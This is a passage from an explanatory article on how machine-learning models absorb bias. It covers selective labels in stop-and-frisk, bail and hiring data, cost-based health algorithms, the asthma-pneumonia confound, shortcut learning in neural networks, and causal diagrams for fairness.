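A larger τ means more prejudice and a lower threshold for Black pedestrians. A data scientist then uses the records of the people officers searched to train a model that predicts contraband from the recorded features, including race.

### Why more prejudice can lower the predicted risk

Suppose a group of Black pedestrians have identical recorded features, but half are calm and have a 0.1 chance of carrying contraband, while half are nervous and have a 0.5 chance. Unbiased officers search anyone whose chance is above 0.3, so they search only the nervous half, and half of those searches find contraband. Since the data don't record nervousness, the model learns a risk of 0.5 for everyone with these features. Officers whose bias lowers the threshold by 0.2 or more (τ ≥ 0.2) search everyone, and the model learns a risk of 0.3, which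 is the group's true average.

Now suppose white pedestrians are the same mix of calm and nervous. Officers search only the nervous ones, so the model predicts a risk of 0.5 for white pedestrians however prejudiced the officers are. If the police used the model to search everyone with a predicted risk above 0.4, they would search all the white pedestrians and none of the Black ones. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

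The general proof uses a simple fact about averages. Consider Black pedestrians with the same recorded features, and let t = c − τ be the officers' threshold.

1. Officers decide by q, which already takes into account everything they see. Among the people they search, the share carrying contraband is therefore the average of q over everyone with q ≥ t. This average is what the model learns.
2. If τ rises, the threshold falls from t to some lower value t′. Officers still search everyone they would have searched before, and they add the people whose q lies between t′ and t.
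3. The people they would have searched anyway all have a q of at least t, so their average is at least t. Each newcomer has a q below t. Adding numbers below an average pulls the average down, so the predicted risk falls.
4. If nobody's q lies between t′ and t, the predicted risk stays the same. In the example, a τ of 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.2 and changes nothing.

For white pedestrians the threshold is c, which doesn't depend on τ, so their predicted risk never changes.

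The result compares the risk a model predicts for a group when it is trained on searches by more and less prejudiced officers. It doesn't show that the model is fair, or that Black pedestrians will get lower scores than white ones, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on fairness. But they point out that if a model trained on prejudiced officers' searches is unfair to Black people, one trained on unprejudiced officers' searches would be even more unfair, because it would give Black people higher risk scores and leave white people's scores the same.

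In hiring, prejudice leaves a group with fewer labels instead of more, but the effect on the model is similar. Suppose half of the Black applicants interview well and have a 0.9 chance of doing the job well, while the other half have a 0.5 chance. A manager who requires a chance of at least 0.5 hires them all, and their success rate in the data is 0.7. A prejudiced manager who requires at least 0.7 from Black applicants hires only those who interview well, and the success rate rises to 0.9. A model trained on the prejudiced manager's data favours Black applicants, but it overestimates them, whereas in the police example prejudice made the model's estimate for the group more accurate. Affirmative action has the opposite effect. A manager who lowers the bar to help a group also lowers that group's average performance in the data, so a model trained on those data will rate its members lower.

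### The same decisions with a different target

The data scientist could instead train a model on everyone the police stopped, to predict whether an officer would search them. In the example, unbiased officers search half of the Black pedestrians and prejudiced officers search all of them, so prejudice raises the model's prediction for Black pedestrians from 0.5 to 1.

Another option is to keep everyone in the data and count people who weren't searched as innocent. Unbiased officers search half the people and find contraband on half of those, or 25% of everyone. Prejudiced officers search everyone and find contraband on 30%.

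| What the model predicts | Training data | Unbiased officers | Prejudiced officers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | People searched | 0.50 | 0.30 | Reverses the bias |
| A search | Everyone stopped | 0.50 | 1.00 | Inherits the bias |
| Contraband, with the unsearched counted as innocent | Everyone stopped | 0.25 | 0.30 | Inherits the bias |

Rambachan and Roth prove that the last two results hold in general. Lowering the threshold can only add searches. An extra search can add a find but never remove one, so neither number can fall.

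The 0.30 in the bottom row is the true risk, so the model is right about Black pedestrians. It underestimates the risk for white pedestrians, predicting 0.25 although they are just as likely to be carrying something. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the predictions for Black pedestrians would find nothing wrong.

Both of these targets are common in practice. Rambachan and Roth note that hiring tools often learn from past hiring decisions, as Gu and Oelke's network did. Competition may not drive firms away from such tools. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), a theoretical analysis, compares a model that copies past hiring decisions with one that learns from the performance of the people hired. Over time, firms do better on average with the performance-based model, which reverses the bias, where there is little discrimination. Where discrimination is severe, they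 do better with the model that copies past decisions and so passes the bias on.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that medical datasets often label untested patients as negative, which is like counting people the police never searched as innocent. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other, without regard to risk. The records will show rates of 16% and 8%, and a model trained on them will learn that the second group is healthier. Undertesting lowers a group's recorded risk and police suspicion raises it, but the model's error hurts the group in both cases.

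Training only on patients who had the test avoids these false negatives. According to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), such a model can learn the true risk with enough data, but it may not correct for bias in decisions about whom to test.

### A simulation with stop-and-frisk records

Rambachan and Roth also tested their theory on records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a programme under which New York police stopped pedestrians and sometimes searched them. The records cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. The analysis uses only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people that led to a search, since only a search shows whether someone had contraband.

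Rambachan and Roth trained a model on one part of these records to estimate risk from race, age, gender, build, time and place, plus the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". They used the estimates to undo some of the searches in the other part. They set a risk threshold for each race and treated everyone below it as if no officer had searched them. They always kept half of the searches, but varied the share of Black people among those kept from 80% to 95%. They then trained new models for each of the three targets without the officers' stated reasons, which stood in for the information that only an officer has.

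As the simulated officers became more prejudiced, the model that predicted contraband among searched people put fewer Black people in the riskier half of its predictions, while the models that predicted the other two targets put more Black people in that half.

The exercise shows that the effect still occurs with realistic features and limited data. It can't show that real officers follow the theory's search rule, because the simulated officers follow it exactly.

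### What the reversal depends on

Bias reversal requires labels that are correct for the people who have them. If prejudiced officers search everyone in the example and also plant evidence on two in seven of the innocent people, the recorded rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the reversal disappears.

The proof also assumes that prejudice takes the form of a different threshold. It still works if officers misjudge risk, as long as their errors are random, are unrelated to the person's actual risk, and follow a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve. But the result may be different if officers hold a false stereotype about a group or find its members' risk harder to judge.

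The proof also assumes that the model has unlimited data. If a prejudiced manager hires only three people from a group, the model has very little data about how members of that group perform, however good those three are.

Removing race from the features can change the outcome too. If the other features reveal a person's race, the reversal still occurs. If they are unrelated to race, prejudice against one group affects the scores of both. In the example, with equal numbers of Black and white pedestrians, a model without race assigns everyone a risk of 0.5 when trained on data from unbiased officers and about 0.37 when trained on data from prejudiced ones. Rambachan and Roth show that when the other features only partly reveal race, the difference between the groups' average scores can move in either direction.

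Finally, the officers must know something that isn't in the data. If the data record everything the officers saw, the people they search are typical of everyone with the same features, and the model learns the right risk no matter how prejudiced the officers are.

A developer who tries to make such a model fair can still bring the prejudice back, as Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*. A common method gives each group its own cut-off so that the groups have equal true positive rates. Suppose that in two groups, the scores of creditworthy applicants are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A bank used to lend to all of these applicants in group A, but only to those scoring above 0.75 in group B. A developer now wants to approve 80% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. In the bank's records of past borrowers, this takes a cut-off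 of 0.6 for group A and 0.8 for group B. But these cut-offs would approve 80% of all creditworthy applicants in group A and only 40% in group B.

Kallus and Zhou looked for this effect in the stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict whether a search would turn up a weapon, and set cut-offs that would target 11% of innocent people in every group among those police had stopped. They then reweighted the records to match the population of the city's precincts. With these weights, the same cut-offs would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people. The exact figures are uncertain because the method assumes that, within each race and precinct, the people police stopped are otherwise like those they didn't stop.

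These results don't contradict Rambachan and Roth's, which come from the same records. Rambachan and Roth ask how prejudice changes the predicted risk when nobody adjusts the model, while Kallus and Zhou assume the predicted risk is correct and ask what happens when someone adjusts the cut-offs.

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) is probably the best source of evidence about a real selection process. It covers New York City bail hearings from 2008 to 2013, in which judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants. A model trained on the released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest).

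To find out how much of this came from selection, Arnold and colleagues needed to know what the detained defendants would have done if released. New York assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges release 85% or more of them. Outcomes among the lenient judges' defendants therefore give a good idea of what would happen if everyone were released, and the researchers extrapolated from those outcomes. Correcting for selection reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial disparity.

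The disparity came from the features instead. Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and a conviction raises the model's prediction of risk. Harsher policing or prosecution of Black people in the past could produce this difference. Arnold and colleagues did not test bias reversal directly, since they did not compare models trained on the decisions of more and less prejudiced judges. But their result suggests that a theory based only on selection may leave out most of the important factors in a real case.

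Guessing the missing labels can amplify existing bias, according to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026). The problem can also sustain itself once a model makes the decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only people with a certain feature, and all of them have good outcomes. The new data then can't show whether the model was wrong to reject the others.

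### Predicting cost instead of need

The choice of target matters even when everyone has an accurate label. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to decide which patients to consider. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that a widely used algorithm had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large hospital. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

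The model's cost predictions were about right for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, care cost an average of $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score where the hospital automatically picked patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. Using cost as the target is much like counting unsearched people as innocent. An illness adds to the cost only if someone treats it, so a group that gets less treatment looks healthier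 than it is.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same features, each to predict a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

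The study's better-known figure is 46.5%. The Black share of automatically selected patients would rise to that level from 17.7% if the hospital kept replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This calculation uses the illnesses patients actually had, which no model can predict perfectly, so the 26.7% is probably a more realistic guide to what a new target would achieve.

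Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients were 19.2% of the people enrolled, and would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the features or the training method.

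### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of its models produced a list of simple rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Slides from a later talk by Caruana, *Transparent ML* (2017), add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

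Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they are treated in intensive care, but 25% would die if they stayed home. Among other pneumonia patients, 10% die under their usual care. A hospital forecasting next winter's deaths should use the 5% figure, as long as it keeps treating asthma patients the same way. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthma patient needs to know the 25% risk of death at home. A model that has learned the 5% figure will rank asthma patients among the safest and recommend sending them home, where they would lose the intensive care that keeps their death rate low.

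Testing the model on more hospital records would not reveal the danger. The patients in the test data received the same care as those in the training data, so a model that predicts 5% for asthma patients will look more accurate than one that predicts 25%. Records of asthma patients who stayed at home would help, but withholding care to collect them would be unethical.

An admission decision should depend on how much the hospital would lower a patient's risk, and even a perfect prediction of the risk at home doesn't measure that. Some patients may be in great danger wherever they are, and Caruana and colleagues point out that hospitals are themselves dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The health-care algorithm has a similar gap, since the programmes assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

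The doctors in this case had no prejudice against asthma patients. They gave them extra attention, and as a result the model's output supported giving them less. As in bias reversal, a group that decision-makers favoured fares worse in the model, but the mechanism is different because the doctors' decisions changed what happened to the patients, not which patients had labels.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network's predictions for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients because they could find and change its weight for asthma.

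Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients of whom 10.86% had died. They used a more accurate type of model that people can still read, and it learned the same pattern for asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed this.

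## When does a model rely on an accidental correlation?

A model is likely to rely on an accidental correlation when the correlated feature predicts the training labels well and is easy to extract from the input. This can happen even if another feature predicts the labels better. The hiring network described earlier received the scores that had decided every past application, but it still learned to rely partly on the applicant's university.

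### Why a test on similar data hides the problem

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background (water or land) matches the type of bird in 95% of the training photographs. The bird's shape gives the right answer only 90% of the time, because some birds are partly hidden. Developers usually test a model on examples randomly held out from the data they collected for training. On this test, a model that uses only the background scores 95% and one that uses only the shape scores 90%, so the developers would pick the background model. On photographs where the background is unrelated to the bird, the background model scores 50% and the shape model still scores 90%.

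A model that used both features would do no better on the developers' test than one that used only the background. If the two features go wrong independently, the background is right and the shape wrong in 9.5% of the photographs (0.95 × 0.10), while the reverse is true in 4.5%. The background is more likely to be right when they disagree, so the most accurate rule for this collection ignores the shape. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure. Because the shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, any procedure that only maximises accuracy on similar data will tend to find it.

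If the link holds in deployment, the shortcut does not reduce accuracy. The background model would remain more accurate than the shape model unless the background matched the bird less than 90% of the time. The background would not count as spurious in that case under the formal definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which requires that a spurious feature add no information about the label in deployment beyond what the core feature (here the shape) provides.

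A good average can hide a serious problem. The background model gets every waterbird on land wrong, even on the test where it scores 95% overall. Researchers therefore also report accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the model handles worst. This worst-group accuracy is 0% for the background model.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network relied on markers in the images that differed between hospitals, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Test images from the same hospitals have the same markers, so they can't reveal this reliance.

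In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) got networks to rely on a correlation that people can hardly see. They assigned each category of a large image collection one of 22 JPEG compression settings, which leave faint traces in the pixels, and varied how many images were compressed with their category's setting. As the link between setting and category became stronger, networks became more accurate on test images compressed in the same way and less accurate on the original test images. Weak links caused no noticeable drop in accuracy.

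Test data from a different source can show whether a model relies on an accidental correlation only if the data lack that correlation. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined models that answer questions about a text. Researchers often test such models on question sets from other sources, but for most of these sets, models trained on them relied on the original set's shortcuts at least as much as models trained on the original set did. A model that uses a shortcut may even score better on such a test.

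### Predictivity and availability

In the bird example, the shortcut was the better predictor of the training labels. A network may also rely on the worse predictor, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why. The paper distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it.

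Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set each feature's predictivity and amplification separately. They generated two hidden numbers for each example, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Both numbers tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other, so the sign of each helped predict the label, and it predicted better when the class averages were further apart. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.90, and the shortcut's was 0.90 or lower. They then multiplied each number by an amplification factor and by its own random direction, which was a list of 100 numbers. They added the two resulting lists and gave the network only the sum.

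The amplification ratio is the shortcut's scaling factor divided by the core feature's. At a ratio of 64, the shortcut has 64 times the relative weight in the input. Changing the ratio adds no information, because anyone who knew the two directions could recover both hidden numbers and undo the scaling. An ideal classifier would therefore make the same decisions at any ratio.

To see what a trained network relied on, Hermann and colleagues tested it on a grid of combinations of the two hidden numbers. If s is the share of its decisions that match the sign of the shortcut, and c the share that match the sign of the core feature, their measure amounts to

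reliance = |2s − 1| − |2c − 1|

The reliance is 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. Suppose a network's output matches both features on the half of the grid where they agree, and matches the shortcut on 80% of the other half. Then it matches the shortcut on a fraction s = 0.9 of the whole grid and the core feature on a fraction c = 0.6. On the half where the features disagree, it matches the shortcut 80% of the time and the core feature 20% of the time, so the reliance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

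Some use of a weaker feature can be right, so the shortcut bias compares the network with the best possible classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the optimal classifier in this set-up gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. A network has a positive bias if it uses the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, even if it relies mostly on the core feature.

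When the core and shortcut features both had a predictivity of 0.90, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For instance, at an amplification ratio of 64, networks were clearly biased toward a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 over a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90.

The bias depended heavily on the type of model. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were nearly free of it. Adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear step was enough to create it, whether the step was ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) or tanh (an S-shaped curve). With the data held fixed, deeper networks were more biased. A feature's availability also depends on more than amplification. When Hermann and colleagues scrambled the core feature by passing it through several layers of a random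 network, other networks favoured the unscrambled shortcut.

In an image version, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours depended on the two hidden numbers. Availability was the shape's size in pixels. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too much on the larger circle when both shapes were equally predictive. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied on it too much even if the circle was less predictive.

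Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the object does, which may be why networks so often rely on them. Hermann and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's. Accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell sharply, and much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Networks relied more on the bird when it was enlarged, or when the background was turned grey or had patches removed, although none of these changes altered how well the background predicted the label.

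### Why training favours the easier feature

One theory of how very wide networks train uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In this theory, the error splits into components that each shrink in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size, t is the training time, and λ is the component's eigenvalue. Components with larger eigenvalues are learned faster. If two components have eigenvalues of 10 and 1, the second error is still at 63% of its original size when the first has fallen to 1%.

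Hermann and colleagues used this theory to analyse two-layer networks and proved that a linear network's output is equally sensitive to both features, however much each is amplified. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is its amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero. A predictivity of 0.85 corresponds to a μ of about 1.04, and 0.90 to about 1.28, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature when that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in a ninth derivative, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

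The analysis also assumes that examples of the same class lie close together. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop that assumption and study shortcuts that arise because most of the examples share them. Their data form clusters, such as waterbirds on water (common) and waterbirds on land (rare). In a linear network, features that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They also keep more influence once training is over. If the centres of the clusters lie at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, the final weight on a cluster's direction is, up to its sign,

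π / (V + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and V is the average variance within clusters. For clusters with 45% and 5% of the data, a tiny variance of 0.001 gives weights of 0.998 and 0.98, so the imbalance hardly matters. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. A shortcut therefore does most damage when the examples are both unbalanced and varied, as real photographs are. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-18, where the labels that the shortcut would give were more available than the true ones.

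Linear models can rely on shortcuts more than Hermann and colleagues' 2023 experiments might suggest. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) studied linear classifiers that work on the internal features of a large network. Training usually keeps the weights small, which favours features with a large variance because they need only a small weight to have a large effect. In one simulation, a magnified shortcut matched the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples, and the inputs also contained a lot of random noise. The classifier used the shortcut for most examples and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Hermann and colleagues' linear models had 3,200 examples and no noise to memorise, which probably explains the difference. Whitening the inputs, which means rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and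 have equal variance, made the classifier rely much more on the core feature.

A shortcut can also delay a network's learning of another feature. In an XOR problem, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input alone helps predict it. Earlier theory showed how many examples a two-layer ReLU network needs to learn this. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that this number is not enough when a simple linear shortcut is present, because the network learns the shortcut first.

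### When models pass up a shortcut

More data may lead a model to a more reliable feature. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which includes the rule and a list of corrections for the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and is wrong 10% of the time, while the real rule takes 5,000 bits and is wrong 1% of the time. Corrections take about 0.47 bits per example for the shortcut and 0.08 for the real rule. The real rule therefore needs 0.39 fewer bits per example, and its total description becomes the shorter one after about 13,000 examples. The theory also predicts that less data can sometimes help, by keeping a model from learning a complicated, unreliable cue.

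*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports experiments that partly support this. Each feature was a string of bits whose value depended on whether an unknown half of the bits contained an odd number of ones. Longer strings are harder to learn, so length controlled availability. With two features and at least 80,000 training examples, both simple feed-forward networks and transformers (the architecture behind language models) learned to use the better feature in every case.

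A harder version had five short features with a predictivity of 0.6 and a long one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted about 99.9% of the training labels but usually failed to learn the long one if it had ten or more bits. Unlimited fresh data helped the feed-forward networks but often made the transformers worse. Paren found in related experiments that more varied data slowed the transformers' training, so they may have needed to train for longer. These are small networks on artificial puzzles, so the 80,000 figure doesn't show how many photographs a real system needs.

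There is also evidence that models that process text do not use every available shortcut. Some methods for repairing a dataset train a deliberately limited model that can use little except shortcuts, for example because it receives only part of each input. They then give less weight to the examples this model gets right, on the assumption that the full model uses the same shortcuts there. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (2021) tested this assumption on two well-known language datasets. In about a third to a half of cases, the limited model failed to predict how the full one behaved, and the two based their decisions on clearly different parts of the input. The full model may have used other shortcuts in those cases.

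### Equally accurate models that behave differently

In the cases so far, one feature was either more predictive or easier to learn than the other. Sometimes two solutions fit the training data almost equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on data like the training data.

A simple model of an epidemic illustrates the idea. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which people infect others and D is the number of days they remain infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

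Something similar happens in neural networks. A number called the random seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. Networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina also varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data, and language models differed by seed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

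Developers can use this to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If the training data favor a shortcut, every copy of the model should fail in much the same way, and developers have to change the data or the training goal. If the copies behave differently, some may already be acceptable, but to find out which, developers need a test in which the suspected correlation doesn't hold.

Differences in error rates between groups of people can also depend on the seed. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobooks. The proportion of words the six versions got wrong had a spread of 0.04 percentage points on other audiobooks and 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The version that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. On another dataset,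 the error rate for Black speakers, whom the system served worst, varied by 4.68 points. Someone auditing a single trained model could therefore mistake an effect of the seed for a lasting effect of the data, or miss a gap that the next version will have. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings greatly reduced the seed's effect but did not eliminate it.

### Do large pretrained vision models still take shortcuts?

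Models that match images with text do rely on accidental correlations, although some are far more resistant than others. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models of this kind. It used ImageNet to test general recognition, and two other tests that contain shortcuts. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the collection. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may suggest the wrong answer.

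The table shows how closely a model's rank on each test followed its size and the amount of its training data. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

| | ImageNet, accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

A model's general accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists relying on accidental correlations. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model did better on ImageNet in 25, but on UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13.

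Selecting the training data carefully seems to help more. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, which is probably too strong because the two averages cover different models. However, filtered data also did better in comparisons that varied only the dataset.

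Developers often take a pretrained network and train only a new last layer for their own task. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) did this with four pretrained networks. Ordinary training gave worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84%, depending on the network and the dataset, while methods designed to resist shortcuts averaged between 63% and 95%. These ranges exclude 33 of the 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy was too low, so the results across all runs are somewhat worse.

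Models that describe images can report things that are not there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, a fairly small model from early 2024, on pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. The model reported that the object was present in 56% to 65% of cases. Further training aimed at this fault reduced the rate to 12% to 23%. The paper does not claim that the fault arises only because objects and settings appear together in the training data.

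Newer models have improved on some tests of unfamiliar images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a gain of 13 percentage points over its predecessor on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. ObjectNet doesn't isolate any one shortcut, though, so the gain could come from better recognition in general.

Training methods also affect whether a model relies on an accidental correlation. Stojnić and colleagues found that widely used pretrained models respond to traces left by the camera and by image processing. Randomly blurring training images, altering their colours and turning some of them grey made a network much less sensitive to these traces. Lower sensitivity is better for recognising objects, but sensitivity to these traces partly explains why some models are good at spotting AI-generated images, where faint traces in the pixels are the real evidence.

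## When is it right for a model to use group information?

A model should use information about people's age, sex or race if the groups really differ in a way that matters to the prediction, and will still differ in the deployment population. It should not use this information if the difference comes from something like unequal treatment or careless labelling. Nobody can tell from the training data alone which case applies.

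A network that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans should take age into account, because the disease is more common in older people. A network that predicts skin cancer from photographs might learn that cancer is more common among one racial group's patients. If the only reason is that this group has poor access to dermatologists, the network will make wrong predictions once access improves. Yet both networks will score better on ordinary test data if they use group information.

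In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives two accounts that would each produce this gap. In one, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while arts departments admit 10%. Nobody looks at gender, but the university admits 59% of men and 45% of women. In the other, department choice makes no difference, and the university admits 24% of men and 10% of women.

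The gap is the same however many applicants the data cover. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) argues more generally that measures of association can't reveal the mechanism behind an unfair result, even with unlimited data. At Berkeley, admission rates by department would at least separate these two accounts, but other rival accounts predict the same data in every record.

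### How causal diagrams work

A causal diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from smoking to bladder cancer means that smoking may affect a person's chance of getting the cancer. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the missing arrows make the stronger claims, because each one rules out a direct effect. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, explain the idea with this example:

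smoking → bladder cancer ← age → deafness

Deafness and bladder cancer occur together more often than chance would predict, because both become more common with age. The link disappears among people of the same age. Smoking and age are unrelated in this diagram, but they become related if a researcher studies only people with bladder cancer. A young patient is more likely to be a smoker than an old one, because age is less likely to explain the cancer. Selecting cases by a variable can therefore create a link between its causes.

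Jones and colleagues draw a similar diagram for medical images. A patient has a disease, Z, which produces visible signs in the image, X_Z. The patient also belongs to a group, A, which produces other features, X_A. The label, Y, records the disease, perhaps with mistakes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_Z would be the look of the lesion and X_A might be the colour of the surrounding skin. The simplest diagram is

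X_Z ← Z → Y and A → X_A

Nothing connects the two halves, so once a model has the disease features, the group features don't help it predict the label:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

Jones and colleagues use "unbiased" in a technical sense, to describe a dataset that meets this condition. A dataset in which age helps predict Alzheimer's fails the condition, even if every record is correct and the patients are typical of those the model will serve.

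### Three ways the condition fails

The condition fails if the group affects how the disease looks, how common it is, or how people label it.

Jones and colleagues use the term "presentation disparity" (A → X_Z) for a difference between groups in how a disease looks. In their example, doctors in one place refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors elsewhere, so the disease is more advanced when they are scanned. A network can recognise the place from traces that the scanner leaves in the image, and learn a different link between appearance and diagnosis for each place. Its predictions would go wrong if the referral policies became the same. But some presentation disparities are legitimate. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, and a model should allow for that.

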